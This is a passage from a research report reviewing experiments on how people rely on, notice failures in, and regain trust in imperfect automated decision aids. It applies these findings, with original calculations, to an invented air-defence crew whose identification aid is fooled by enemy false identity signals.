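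Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, avoided that weakness by using many more trials. They paid 32 students to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. After practice, each student did 80 trials, half of them with a failure. The screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether the student had been right. One 60 per cent reliable aid caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, while another gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures.

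Students with the false-alarm aid were worse than unaided students at telling failures from normal readings, and took 1.9 seconds to respond instead of 0.8. Students whose aid missed failures did not differ significantly from unaided students on either measure. Taken together, the two groups with unreliable aids also did worse on the joystick task. The largest losses in Rein and colleagues' table came from the published version of this experiment.

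An aid that sounds an alarm in 72 of 80 trials takes up people's attention even when they reject its advice. Ignorance cannot explain much of the harm, because these students knew what kind of errors to expect and saw the right answer after every trial. Blind obedience does not explain it either, since they followed only 35 per cent of the false alarms.

It is less clear that false alarms are generally worse than misses. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, gave student pilots a collision warning that was 75 per cent reliable. The pilots judged conflicts more accurately and flew better when the warning gave four false alarms for every miss than when the two were equally common. Which is worse probably depends on how hard it is to check an alarm and what else the person has to do.

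### Events that unaided people catch

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared how people handled the same events with and without an aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students flew a simple simulator, tracking a target with a joystick and pressing buttons when a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half had an aid that announced each event and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid was not completely reliable, but said the gauges and map were always right.

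In a session with 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 of them (3 per cent). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the screen, and only one student followed none.

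The aid was still worth having in this experiment. Aided students responded correctly to 88.7 events out of 100, compared with 83.7 for unaided students, because the aid helped with the many events it got right. The study shows that an aid can raise the total score while making people much worse on particular events, which an enemy could exploit if it can choose which cases the aid gets wrong.

The aid gave correct instructions 94 per cent of the time, but the students estimated about 82 per cent on average. Even students who underrated the aid followed most of its wrong instructions, so low trust on a questionnaire may be a poor guide to what people will do.

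Skitka also tested some obvious remedies on 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did putting the word "Verify" next to every instruction. Telling students they had to verify the aid's instructions did not significantly help. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance cut the number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed.

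Professional pilots make similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, although they later said on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

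### Why people keep using a poor aid

Wickens and Colcombe note that people rely less on an aid as it gets worse, but may keep using it even when they would do better to ignore it. The best summary of how much people adjust is Schuler's (2024) review of 22 experiments in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*. In all of them, people did another job alongside the one the aid helped with. For every ten-point drop in accuracy from one aid to another, people followed the aid without checking about six points less often.

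Schuler takes a fairly kind view of these people. They usually followed the aid without checking when it was very accurate, and usually checked it once its reliability fell to somewhere between 60 and 70 per cent. This range is close to Wickens and Dixon's crossover point, so people may be switching at roughly the right level of reliability. But only two or three of the studies measured checking directly, and the studies, like the other experiments, mostly involved people who had time to get used to the aid.

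Operators stick with a poor aid partly because checking it takes time. By Schuler's rule, a check is worthwhile if the chance that the aid is wrong, multiplied by the benefit of correcting it, is greater than the loss from the time spent checking. Suppose that, for the air-defence crew, the benefit of correcting a missed hostile aircraft is 20 times that loss. The crew should then check "harmless" labels if more than 5 per cent of them are wrong. In the exercises, two of 79 were wrong (2.5 per cent), so it made sense to accept them. On the first night, 11 of 88 are wrong (12.5 per cent), so the crew should check every one, but they will check none if they still go by the exercise figures.

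Aviation Today lists some other reasons, proposed by Skitka and colleagues. People take mental shortcuts and put in less effort when they share a job, even with a computer. They may also treat a computer as an authority, especially if they think it is cleverer than they are. Skitka found some support for the idea of shared effort, because students who said the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, and it does not show whether the students' view of the aid or their errors came first.

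### People working with modern AI

Experiments with newer AI have not produced a better crossover point. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. This is a harsher test than Wickens and Dixon's. A person can improve a lot with an AI's help and still do worse than the AI alone, so the finding does not mean that people would usually do better without the AI.

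In some cases an unreliable aid is clearly better than none. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) re-examines an experiment in which 643 workers answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two chatbots released in 2024. The help raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though they gave the chatbots' answers only about a quarter of the weight they should have. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether court judgments met a list of requirements. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following the remaining mistakes. This net gain is to be expected, because the assistant was more accurate than unaided reviewers on every requirement.

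On questions where the AI has low confidence, the results look more like the older ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports on 122 such questions. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right, but did not significantly help when it was wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with several kinds of AI help. The kinds that helped most when the AI was right did the most harm when it was wrong, so there was no overall gain.

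Showing people the evidence the AI had found, without its verdict, worked better. Accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent where the AI was right, and did not fall where it was wrong. An air-defence aid could show a crew the radar return and flight plan without a label. But this helps only if the evidence is genuine, and an enemy who sends a false identity signal has tampered with the evidence.

### What a surprise adds

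A simple model shows why people's expectations matter so much. It is an original simplification, with three quantities:

- h is the share of cases that people get right without the aid.
- r is the aid's reliability.
- d is reliance, the share of cases in which people accept the aid's output without checking.

If people judge all the remaining cases as well as they would without the aid, then:

accuracy with the aid = dr + (1 − d)h

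loss compared with no aid = d(h − r)

The invented crew get 75 tracks in 100 right by hand, so h is 0.75. If they accept the aid's label on nine tracks in ten, d is 0.9. When the aid is 95 per cent reliable, their accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.75, or 0.93. If a heavy general attack cuts its reliability to 40 per cent and they keep accepting its labels at the same rate, their accuracy falls to 0.435, far below the 0.75 they would get by hand.

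| Reliance (d) | Accuracy when r = 0.95 | Accuracy when r = 0.70 | Accuracy when r = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.705 | 0.435 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.725 | 0.575 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In the model, an aid becomes worse than none when its accuracy falls below h, the accuracy of the people using it, whatever their level of trust. Trust earned in peacetime determines how much they then lose, and also how much they gain while the aid is working. A suspicious crew would therefore lose less under attack but benefit much less from the aid the rest of the time.

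The experiments with steady error rates probably understate the loss from a sudden drop in accuracy, because people in them had a chance to adjust. If reliance falls by about six points for every ten points of accuracy, as in Schuler's review, people used to a 40 per cent reliable aid would have a reliance, d, of about 0.6 instead of 0.9. They would lose about 0.21 compared with working alone, while a crew taken by surprise would lose 0.315, about 50 per cent more.

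Relying heavily on the aid can still be worthwhile. If every decision matters equally, relying on this aid brings a net benefit as long as fewer than 36 per cent of decisions come under attack. If errors under attack are ten times as harmful, the limit is about 5 per cent. The level of reliance does not affect these limits, because it scales the gains and losses equally.

Skitka and colleagues' results allow a rough check on the model. On the 88 events where their aid was right, aided students got 94 per cent right and unaided students 82 per cent. On the 12 where it was wrong, aided students got 47 per cent right and unaided students 99 per cent. If students kept behaving the same way as the aid got worse, it would become worse than none at a reliability of about 80 per cent, which is close to the unaided students' overall score of 84 per cent and well above 0.70. The calculation is crude,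 partly because the researchers counted any response to an unannounced event as a success. But people who have not yet noticed a change will go on behaving as before, so this estimate may be a better guide to a sudden loss of accuracy than the published crossover points.

The model assumes that people accept the aid's output equally often whether it is right or wrong, although the reviewers of court judgments caught most of the mistakes. It also ignores distraction, which caused much of the harm in the drone experiments. And it treats each case as a choice between the aid's answer and the person's own, when people often combine the two. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* argues that the aid's benefit then depends on how much its evidence overlaps with the person's. An aid that uses the same radar picture as the crew adds less than one with a separate sensor,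 and a single false signal can fool both the aid and the crew.

### From the laboratory to a radar post

In Wickens and Dixon's studies, people could always see the raw data, and in Skitka's the raw data were always right. A crew with a minute to judge each track may not have time to check the raw data, and the enemy may have corrupted them. An attack could then lower h as well as r. If the crew's own accuracy also fell to 50 per cent, an aid that was right 40 per cent of the time would lower their accuracy by only 9 percentage points, and switching it off would help little.

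Most participants were students with little at stake beyond course credit or a few dollars. Metzger and Parasuraman, however, in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, put 14 military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience in an F-16 simulator, where they directed four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. Participants identified targets less accurately when the system's recommendations were bad. But nobody flew the missions without recommendations, so the experiment cannot show whether bad ones were worse than none.

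Some military crews may have no workable way of doing the job unaided. If dozens of missiles arrive within a few minutes, people sorting radar tracks by hand might get only a quarter of them right in time. An aid that was right 40 per cent of the time would be an improvement, and the crew should keep it on even though 40 per cent is far below every published crossover point. A force that exercises its crews only with the aid switched on will not know h, so it cannot work out how inaccurate the aid would have to become before crews should turn it off.

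## Experiments on noticing that an aid has become less accurate

A crew who get 75 tracks in 100 right by hand should stop relying on an aid that does worse than that, but first they have to notice that it does. In the experiments with steady error rates, people had little to notice because the experimenters had usually warned them about the errors or let them practise with the error-prone aid. In other experiments, people got used to a good aid before it failed without warning. Their opinion of it fell after a large drop in accuracy, although with a delay, as long as they learned after each case whether the aid had been right. Small drops were much harder to notice, and a selective attack may cause only a small drop in average accuracy.

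### The first failure after a good record

In the simplest experiments, the aid fails only once. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, used a flight simulation with three tasks: tracking, managing fuel and watching the engines. One group did all three tasks while automation dealt with engine malfunctions, and the automation failed once. A second group only watched the engines, and a third did a simple visual watching task.

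People doing all three jobs were worse at catching the automation's one failure than at catching engine malfunctions they handled by hand. More of them caught the failure in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. People who only watched the engines did equally well early and late. A separate group with a simple watching task also got worse over time, so some of the decline probably comes from waiting for a rare event rather than from trust in the automation.

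Constant reliability seems to make an aid's failures harder to catch. In a similar simulation, 40 people did two tasks by hand in four half-hour sessions while automation monitored the system for malfunctions. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than people whose automation switched between low and high reliability every ten minutes.

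How an aid fails also affects how well people perform. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) gave people an aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated process-control system. After several trials with perfect advice, the aid unexpectedly either disappeared or gave a wrong diagnosis. Losing the aid made people slower and somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

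An enemy may be able to remove a crew's labels with heavy jamming or give the crew a wrong label with a false identity. An enemy who could do either would usually gain more from the false identity, at least until the crew found out.

In war, an aid is also likely to fail at a bad moment. *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance* describes an experiment in which people handled several routine faults in a simulated process and then lost their diagnostic aid just as a new fault occurred. They were significantly worse at diagnosing and managing that fault.

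People with relevant experience have the same trouble. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, reports on 48 people who had worked in air traffic control and who used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. The aid was perfect for several blocks of traffic, and then it recommended a manoeuvre that would send one aircraft into the path of another. While the aid was right, the controllers did much better with it than without it, but their success rate dropped sharply the first time it failed.

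Wickens gives three reasons why people cope badly when automation fails. They may not notice the failure, because they have stopped watching the automation. If they do notice, they may not understand what is wrong, because they have not been making the decisions themselves. And their manual skills may have faded. The first time the automation fails is particularly bad, because nobody expects it.

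Half of the controllers had an extra display that showed the aircraft from the side, with their altitudes, which an ordinary radar screen does not. Their performance fell much less when the aid failed. A display that explains the aid's reasoning may be less useful. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose uncrewed vehicles for missions with an aid that was 65 or 90 per cent reliable. When the display showed the aid's calculations in more detail, people with the 65 per cent aid no longer rejected more of its correct advice than people with the 90 per cent aid did. People with the 90 per cent aid still accepted more of its wrong advice, perhaps because they seldom checked it. The altitude display showed controllers the traffic itself, so they could see the danger without working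 through the aid's reasoning.

### How much of the job the aid does

Researchers use "degree of automation" to mean how much of a job an aid does. An aid can point out aircraft that need attention, identify which are hostile, recommend what to do, or act unless someone stops it. An aid that does more of the job helps more while it works but leaves people worse off when it fails. Wickens named his talk after this pattern, which he calls the lumberjack effect because a taller tree falls harder.

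In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the claim that more automation tends to improve performance while it works and worsen it when it fails. They had earlier tested this claim by combining 18 experiments. The average correlation between degree of automation and performance was 0.51 while the automation worked, and −0.34 in the nine experiments where people had to take over after a breakdown.

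The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared aids that only assess the situation with aids that also help choose an action, with averages of 0.68 and −0.90. However, only a few of the six measured what happened after a breakdown. This pattern is a reason to prefer an aid that labels tracks to one that recommends which to shoot at. But a breakdown in this analysis meant that the automation stopped completely and people had to take over, whereas a crew whose aid gives plausible wrong labels may not realise that they need to.

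It is also unclear how far the result applies to professionals. Most of the 18 experiments used students, and when Jamieson and Skraaning tested trained operators on a realistic simulation of a nuclear power plant, they did not find the effect. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply that a valve in the plant failed while the operators' aid, a computer system that guided them through procedures, kept working. They also suspect that eight crews in each condition were too few, but they accept that the question is still open for complex real settings. Whether the aid itself has failed matters in air defence too, because a good aid may help a crew deal with an unexpected raid, but not if the raiders have deceived the aid.

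A newer experiment complicates the preference for simpler aids. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) had 192 people do simulated air traffic control with an aid that failed once. One group's aid highlighted pairs of aircraft that might collide and left people to resolve the conflicts, while a second group's aid resolved them itself. A third group had both aids and only the resolving aid failed, and in a fourth group both failed.

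| Aids in use | What failed | Share who missed the failure, compared with the resolving aid alone |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |
| Both | Both | 15 points higher |
| Both | Resolving only | 8 points lower |

The simpler aid was therefore much worse when it failed, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Bowden and colleagues suggest that people relied too much on the highlighting to show them where to look. An enemy could exploit this by hiding from an aid that only draws attention to things, even though a person makes every decision.

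People whose highlighting still worked noticed the failure of the resolving aid 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had only the resolving aid. A second aid can therefore help people notice that the first has failed, but one attack could disable both if they depend on the same radar.

### Changes that nobody announces

An experiment with a single failure can show whether people catch one error, but not how they change their minds about an aid when it starts to make many. Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) studied such changes in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, using a task in which people sorted vessels on a sea chart into six types. Each person chose a type, rated their confidence in it, and then saw the aid's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. The screen then showed the correct answer, and the person estimated the chance that the aid's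 next recommendation would be right.

In one experiment, participants were told that the aid had been 90 per cent reliable in the past, and it stayed that reliable for the first 40 vessels. For the next 40, its reliability dropped to 70, 50 or 30 per cent, depending on the group. It then returned to 90 per cent for the last 80. Nobody told the participants about either change.

People's estimates of the aid's reliability were inaccurate even before the reliability changed. When it did change, their estimates moved on average towards the true value, but lagged behind it and never fully caught up. They also stayed low for a while after the aid recovered. The estimates were strongly affected by whether the aid's latest recommendation had been right.

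People were more likely to accept the aid's advice when they thought it was more reliable than they were, which is close to the right rule for deciding when to use an aid. But after a period of low reliability, how often they accepted its advice no longer matched what they believed about it. A commander who asks a crew how accurate their aid is may therefore learn little about how they will use it.

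### How an estimate follows the outcomes

A simple formula called the delta rule describes this kind of learning fairly well. After each case, a person moves their estimate part of the way towards what has just happened:

new estimate = old estimate + a × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate, a, is between 0 and 1 and sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose a crew's estimate is 0.95 and their learning rate is 0.05. One error lowers the estimate to 0.9025, while one correct label raises it only to 0.9525. An error has more effect because it is further from what the crew expected.

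The rule gives more weight to recent cases than to old ones. Someone who thinks the aid's reliability never changes should instead weight all cases equally. Such a person would be slow to notice an attack, and even slower after a long peace.

An original example shows the difference. Suppose that a heavy general attack cuts the aid's reliability from 0.95 to 0.40, and that the crew learn after every track whether the label was right. They should stop relying on the aid when their estimate drops to 0.75, which is how well they do by hand. With the delta rule, the average estimate after n tracks is:

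0.40 + 0.55 × (1 − a)ⁿ

With a learning rate of 0.05, this falls to 0.75 after about nine tracks. The last column of the table assumes that until then the crew rely on the aid as much as they did in peacetime, which adds 0.315 errors per track, as calculated earlier.

| How the crew learn | Tracks before the estimate falls to 0.75 | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|
| Delta rule, learning rate 0.05 | 9 | 3 |
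| Delta rule, learning rate 0.02 | 23 | 7 |
| Equal weight, after 100 exercise tracks | 58 | 18 |
| Equal weight, after 400 exercise tracks | 229 | 72 |

A crew who give every track equal weight take longer to stop relying on the aid when they have more experience with it. If they have seen four times as many exercise tracks, they take about four times as long.

Fortunately, few people seem to learn this way. Researchers tested how well eight models of learning fit the estimates made by 240 students in Hutchinson and colleagues' vessel experiments. Counting only students for whom one model was clearly the best, the equal-weight model fit best for at most 9 per cent in any condition.

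A version of the delta rule with two speeds did best overall. In this model, a person keeps a slow estimate and a fast one, and normally reports the slow one. If the two differ by more than some threshold, that suggests something has changed, so the person reports the fast one. The model did best in seven of the eight conditions and came second in the eighth, largely because of one unusual participant.

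The two speeds help explain why people reacted so strongly to the latest error without completely forgetting the longer record. For example, with invented numbers, a person might have a slow learning rate of 0.02, a fast one of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.2, with both estimates starting at 0.95. After one error, the slow estimate is 0.93 and the fast one is 0.67. The gap is above the threshold, so the person reports the fast estimate. If the next label is correct, the fast estimate rises to 0.77, the gap narrows to less than 0.2 and the person goes back to reporting the slow estimate of 0.93.

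Such a person would respond quickly to a heavy attack, because repeated errors would keep the fast estimate low. Scattered errors would have little lasting effect, because a few correct labels would end the brief doubt each one caused. An enemy could exploit this by making the aid wrong on only one track in ten.

Individual students also differed widely from the average. One model clearly fitted best for 83 per cent of them, though which model it was varied from student to student. Within this group, one of the two delta rules fitted best for 26 to 61 per cent, depending on the condition. Another 9 to 37 per cent left their estimate alone until it seemed badly wrong and then changed it in a jump. For 7 to 47 per cent, the best model had no learning, and this was particularly common when the aid's accuracy dropped only from 90 to 70 per cent. Some of the students who showed no learning may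 not have been trying, since they took part for course credit.

Operators might learn faster or slower than these students. Unlike the students, they have good reason to care whether the aid is right. But the students had no other job to do and had to give a new estimate after every vessel, which kept their attention on the aid's accuracy. They had also seen only 40 recommendations before the first change. Operators with years of good experience may be more certain of their opinion of the aid and change it only after something dramatic.

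### Small falls

The falls in the vessel experiments were large, up to 60 percentage points. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, tested how small a fall people can notice. Sixty people checked smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an aid. In each of 12 scenarios, they first got used to an aid that was 75 or 90 per cent reliable, usually over 60 trials. They then did 100 more trials, in which its reliability stayed the same or was 5 or 10 points lower. They were told to press a button marked "Failure" when they first judged that the aid had got worse and stayed worse.

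Tan and colleagues worked out how large the fall would have to be for half of people to have reported a failure by a given trial:

| Trials completed | Fall needed, from 75% reliable | Fall needed, from 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.16 points | 15.67 points |
| 40 | 10.14 points | 9.65 points |
| 60 | 6.44 points | 7.12 points |
| 80 | 4.14 points | 5.62 points |
| 100 | 2.52 points | 4.59 points |

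The figures above 10 points are extrapolations, because nobody in the experiment saw a fall that large. The results show only that most people did not report falls of up to 10 points within 20 trials.

After 80 or 100 trials, people needed a larger fall in accuracy to report a failure if the aid had started at 90 per cent rather than 75 per cent. But Tan and colleagues' fitted curves imply that they were also less likely to report a failure when nothing had changed. Over 100 trials, a typical person had about a 9 per cent chance of doing so with the 90 per cent aid, compared with about 31 per cent with the 75 per cent aid. A good record therefore seems to make people slower to report real failures but less likely to report false ones, which does not show that they are worse at telling a failing aid from a sound one.

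The selective attack described earlier affects 5 per cent of tracks and makes the aid wrong on most of them, which lowers its average accuracy by 3.8 points. According to the curve for an aid that starts at 90 per cent, a typical person would have about a 2 per cent chance of reporting a fall of that size within 20 trials, and about a 40 per cent chance within 100. The margin of error around the 100-trial threshold runs from 3.54 to 5.61 points, so the true chance could be slightly above half. People also varied widely. After 100 trials, the chance is about 9 per cent for someone one standard deviation more reluctant than average to report a failure, and about 82 per cent for someone one standard deviation less reluctant.

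These chances are probably higher than a real crew's. The participants were looking for a failure, and eight of their 12 scenarios contained one. They also checked each of the aid's outputs themselves. A crew after a quiet year of patrols have no such reason to suspect a failure, and in that example their aid starts at 96 per cent, a better record than any in the experiment.

### Seeing a change that is not there

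People can also decide too quickly that something has changed. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*, Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024) had 20 students watch a robot arm in virtual reality sort objects into two bins. The robot put 25, 50 or 75 per cent of them in the correct bin. When a student felt they understood the robot's reliability, they pressed a button, and its reliability then rose, fell or stayed the same. The student kept watching until they were confident about the new level, then said which of the three had happened.

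| True change | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| 25 points | 48% |
| 50 points | 67% |

When nothing had changed, students did hardly better than guessing among the three answers. One reason is that they usually decided after only five to seven objects. Students who watched longer tended to do better.

Furuya and colleagues argue that the students also did worse than they would have by simple counting. For example, when the robot's accuracy improved from 50 to 75 per cent, a student who reported an improvement after at least four correct objects out of six would have been right 83 per cent of the time, but only half of the students' actual answers were right. This comparison overstates the advantage of counting, because a student using the same rule would also report an improvement 34 per cent of the time when the robot's accuracy had stayed at 50 per cent.

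This experiment used a very different task from Tan and colleagues', so its results need not conflict with their finding that few people reported anything in the first 20 trials. Furuya and colleagues' students watched robots that performed poorly, had nothing else to do and had to give a verdict before they could move on. If a commander warns an air-defence crew that the enemy can fool their aid and asks whether it still works, the crew may behave more like these students.

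A crew who judge an aid from a handful of tracks will sometimes abandon one that is still accurate. With a 95 per cent reliable aid, the chance of two or more errors in any seven tracks is only 4 per cent. Over 98 tracks, or 14 groups of seven, the chance that at least one group contains two or more errors is 47 per cent. A crew who see 100 tracks a night could therefore mistake chance errors for the start of an attack about every second night.

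### How much evidence there is to notice

Some changes are hard to notice because the outcomes contain little evidence of them. We can gauge how little by imagining an observer who never gets tired or distracted, sees every outcome, and knows exactly how accurate the aid would be under attack. The observer initially believes there is a 50% chance of an attack.

In the heavy general attack, the error rate rises from 5 to 60 per cent, so an error is 12 times as likely as in peacetime and a few errors are enough to reveal the attack. In the selective attack, the error rate rises only from 4 to 7.8 per cent, so each error is about twice as likely as before and could easily be an ordinary one. The table gives original calculations of roughly how many outcomes the observer needs, on average, to reach odds of 100 to 1 that the attack is real.

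| Attack | Change in accuracy | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy general attack | 95% to 40% | 4 |
| Selective attack on 5% of tracks | 96% to 92.2% | 310 |
| The invented crew's first night, all tracks | 95% to 86% | 79 |
| The same night, hostile tracks only | 90% to 45% | 8 |

Even a perfect observer who saw 100 tracks a night would need more than three nights to be sure of the 3.8-point fall, so people who miss it within 100 trials are not necessarily complacent.

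The last two rows show that an observer can notice the loss of accuracy sooner by keeping a separate score for hostile aircraft, because correct labels for harmless aircraft dilute the evidence. The observer then needs to see about eight hostile aircraft. If 20 of every 100 tracks are hostile, that takes about 40 tracks instead of 79.

However, a crew can keep separate scores only for groups they have thought of. If the enemy disguises only aircraft coming from the north at low altitude, a single score for all hostile aircraft will understate the problem. But if the crew keep dozens of separate scores, each will be based on very few tracks, and some will look bad by chance.

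### When nobody says whether the aid was right

These experiments depend almost entirely on feedback. Hutchinson and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after every vessel, and Gegoff and colleagues showed it after every mission. The students in the robot experiment could see whether each object went into the right bin. Li (2025), in *Effect of Reliability Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, cites earlier research showing that people are not sensitive to an aid's reliability without such feedback or an accurate description.

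In combat, a crew may learn the truth about only some of the tracks. If they learn it for one track in ten, chosen at random, the delta-rule crew with a learning rate of 0.05 need about 90 tracks to give up on the aid in the heavy attack, instead of the nine they need when they learn the truth about every track. By then they have made about 28 more errors than they would have made by hand. With a learning rate of 0.02, they need about 230 tracks and make about 72 extra errors.

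Delayed feedback can be just as harmful. Suppose the crew find out what every track was only at a debriefing the next morning. They will have handled all 100 of the first night's tracks with their peacetime opinion of the aid and made about 32 extra errors, however quickly they learn from feedback.

In practice, the tracks whose true identities a crew learn are not random either. If the invented crew can confirm only the labels of harmless aircraft on the first night, their estimate of the aid's accuracy rises from 95 per cent towards 96 during the attack, and a crew that learned faster would reach 96 sooner.

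A crew with no feedback can still compare the aid's labels with their own judgement. If the aid is 95 per cent reliable, the crew are right 75 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated to the aid's, they should disagree with it on 27.5 per cent of the tracks they check. If its reliability falls to 40 per cent, they should disagree on 55 per cent. The perfect observer would need about 28 comparisons to detect the change, compared with four known outcomes. A crew that checks only one track in ten, as in the earlier example, would need about 280 tracks to make those comparisons.

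Comparing one's own judgements with the aid's works much less well against a selective attack. When the aid's reliability drops from 95 to 86 per cent, the expected disagreement rate rises only from 27.5 to 32 per cent, and the observer would need more than 900 comparisons to detect the change. If the false identity misleads the crew as well as the aid, they will agree with the aid on the tracks that the enemy has disguised.

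## Experiments on trust after a failure, and attacks meant to destroy it

On the second night of the invented war, the crew's aid was as accurate as it had been in the exercises, but they had switched it off. Of several experiments on how people treat an aid after it fails, some found that distrust outlasts the failure and others that it fades quickly. The results may differ because only some of the experiments let people see that the aid was right again. An enemy may also want to cause this distrust, and one experiment has tested which errors damage trust most.

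### Whether trust comes back

In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) showed 98 people patterns of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49 and asked which colour was more common. An aid recommended an answer each time. Over 300 trials, its reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the other, in steps of 10 points. The researchers warned everyone that the aid's accuracy might vary but never revealed the right answers.

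Trust fell in both groups. In the group whose aid got worse, trust fell after a delay, much as in the experiments on noticing. In the group whose aid improved, trust kept falling even after the aid had become perfect. Another 49 people used an aid whose reliability rose from 70 to 100 per cent. Their trust increased over the first four of six blocks, then levelled off. Starting with a very unreliable aid may therefore do lasting damage to trust that starting with a mediocre one does not.

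Researchers at the Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab suggest that people who began with the 50 per cent aid soon decided their own judgement was better. They then paid less attention to its recommendations, which, without feedback, were their only way to learn that it had improved.

The result is less certain than it looks, because the same laboratory failed to repeat it. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave 80 people almost the same task, but had them answer before they saw the aid's recommendation. Trust did not change significantly in either group. How often people switched to the aid's answer did change, rising in the group whose aid improved and falling in the group whose aid got worse, although neither trend was significant on its own.

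This may have happened even if people didn't notice how accurate the aid was. A perfect aid disagrees with someone only when that person is wrong, and people are probably less sure of their wrong answers. An aid that is right 50 per cent of the time also disagrees with many of their right answers, which they are more likely to defend.

Neither experiment matches the situation of a crew whose aid fails after a long good record and then recovers. Hutchinson and colleagues' vessel experiment came closer, and people's estimates stayed low for a while after the aid had recovered, even with feedback. But *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that trust came back quickly. Its 326 participants watched videos of a robot arm trying to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, they staked $2 of their pay on either the robot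 or a coin toss. Many chose the coin toss after seeing the robot fail, but they returned to the robot after seeing it succeed.

People could easily see when that robot succeeded, and each bet was a new decision with money at stake. A crew could get similar evidence by leaving their aid running while they work by hand and comparing its labels with what they later learn about each track. If they switch it off, their distrust may last because they get no evidence to correct it.

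### How much one error counts

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured trust after every recommendation. They showed 75 people a series of pictures and later tested their memory of them over 40 trials. In each trial, participants chose a picture, saw an aid's recommendation, chose again and learned whether their final choice was right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable.

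| Person's first choice | Aid | Person's final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

On these averages, it takes about three correct recommendations to regain the trust lost through one error. This imbalance, which researchers sometimes call a negativity bias, is not necessarily a bias. Under the delta rule, someone who expects an aid to be right 80 per cent of the time changes their estimate four times as much after an error as after a success.

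The reaction in the last row of the table is harder to defend. People lost more trust when they had followed the aid's advice and given up a right answer than when they had ignored the same kind of bad advice. The aid was equally wrong in both cases, so they were partly judging it by the outcome. A crew may likewise lose more trust after a wrong label on a bomber that destroys a fuel depot than after the same error on one that misses its target.

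At the end, trust averaged 74 with the 80 per cent aid and 82 with the 90 per cent aid. The invented crew's aid was right 86 per cent of the time on the first night. If the crew had learned the truth about every track and reacted like these participants, their trust might have settled between those two averages. That would be a mild response to 11 missed hostile aircraft, and real crews would presumably react more strongly, since nobody died when the picture aid was wrong.

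The timing of a failure also matters. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had people take a real robot through a slalom course. They could let it drive itself or share the steering, and other tasks kept them busy enough to need its help. The robot's reliability dropped at the start, in the middle or near the end of a run. These drops affected people's trust and when and how often they changed the robot's mode. Trust was more closely tied to people's own actions than to how well the robot performed.

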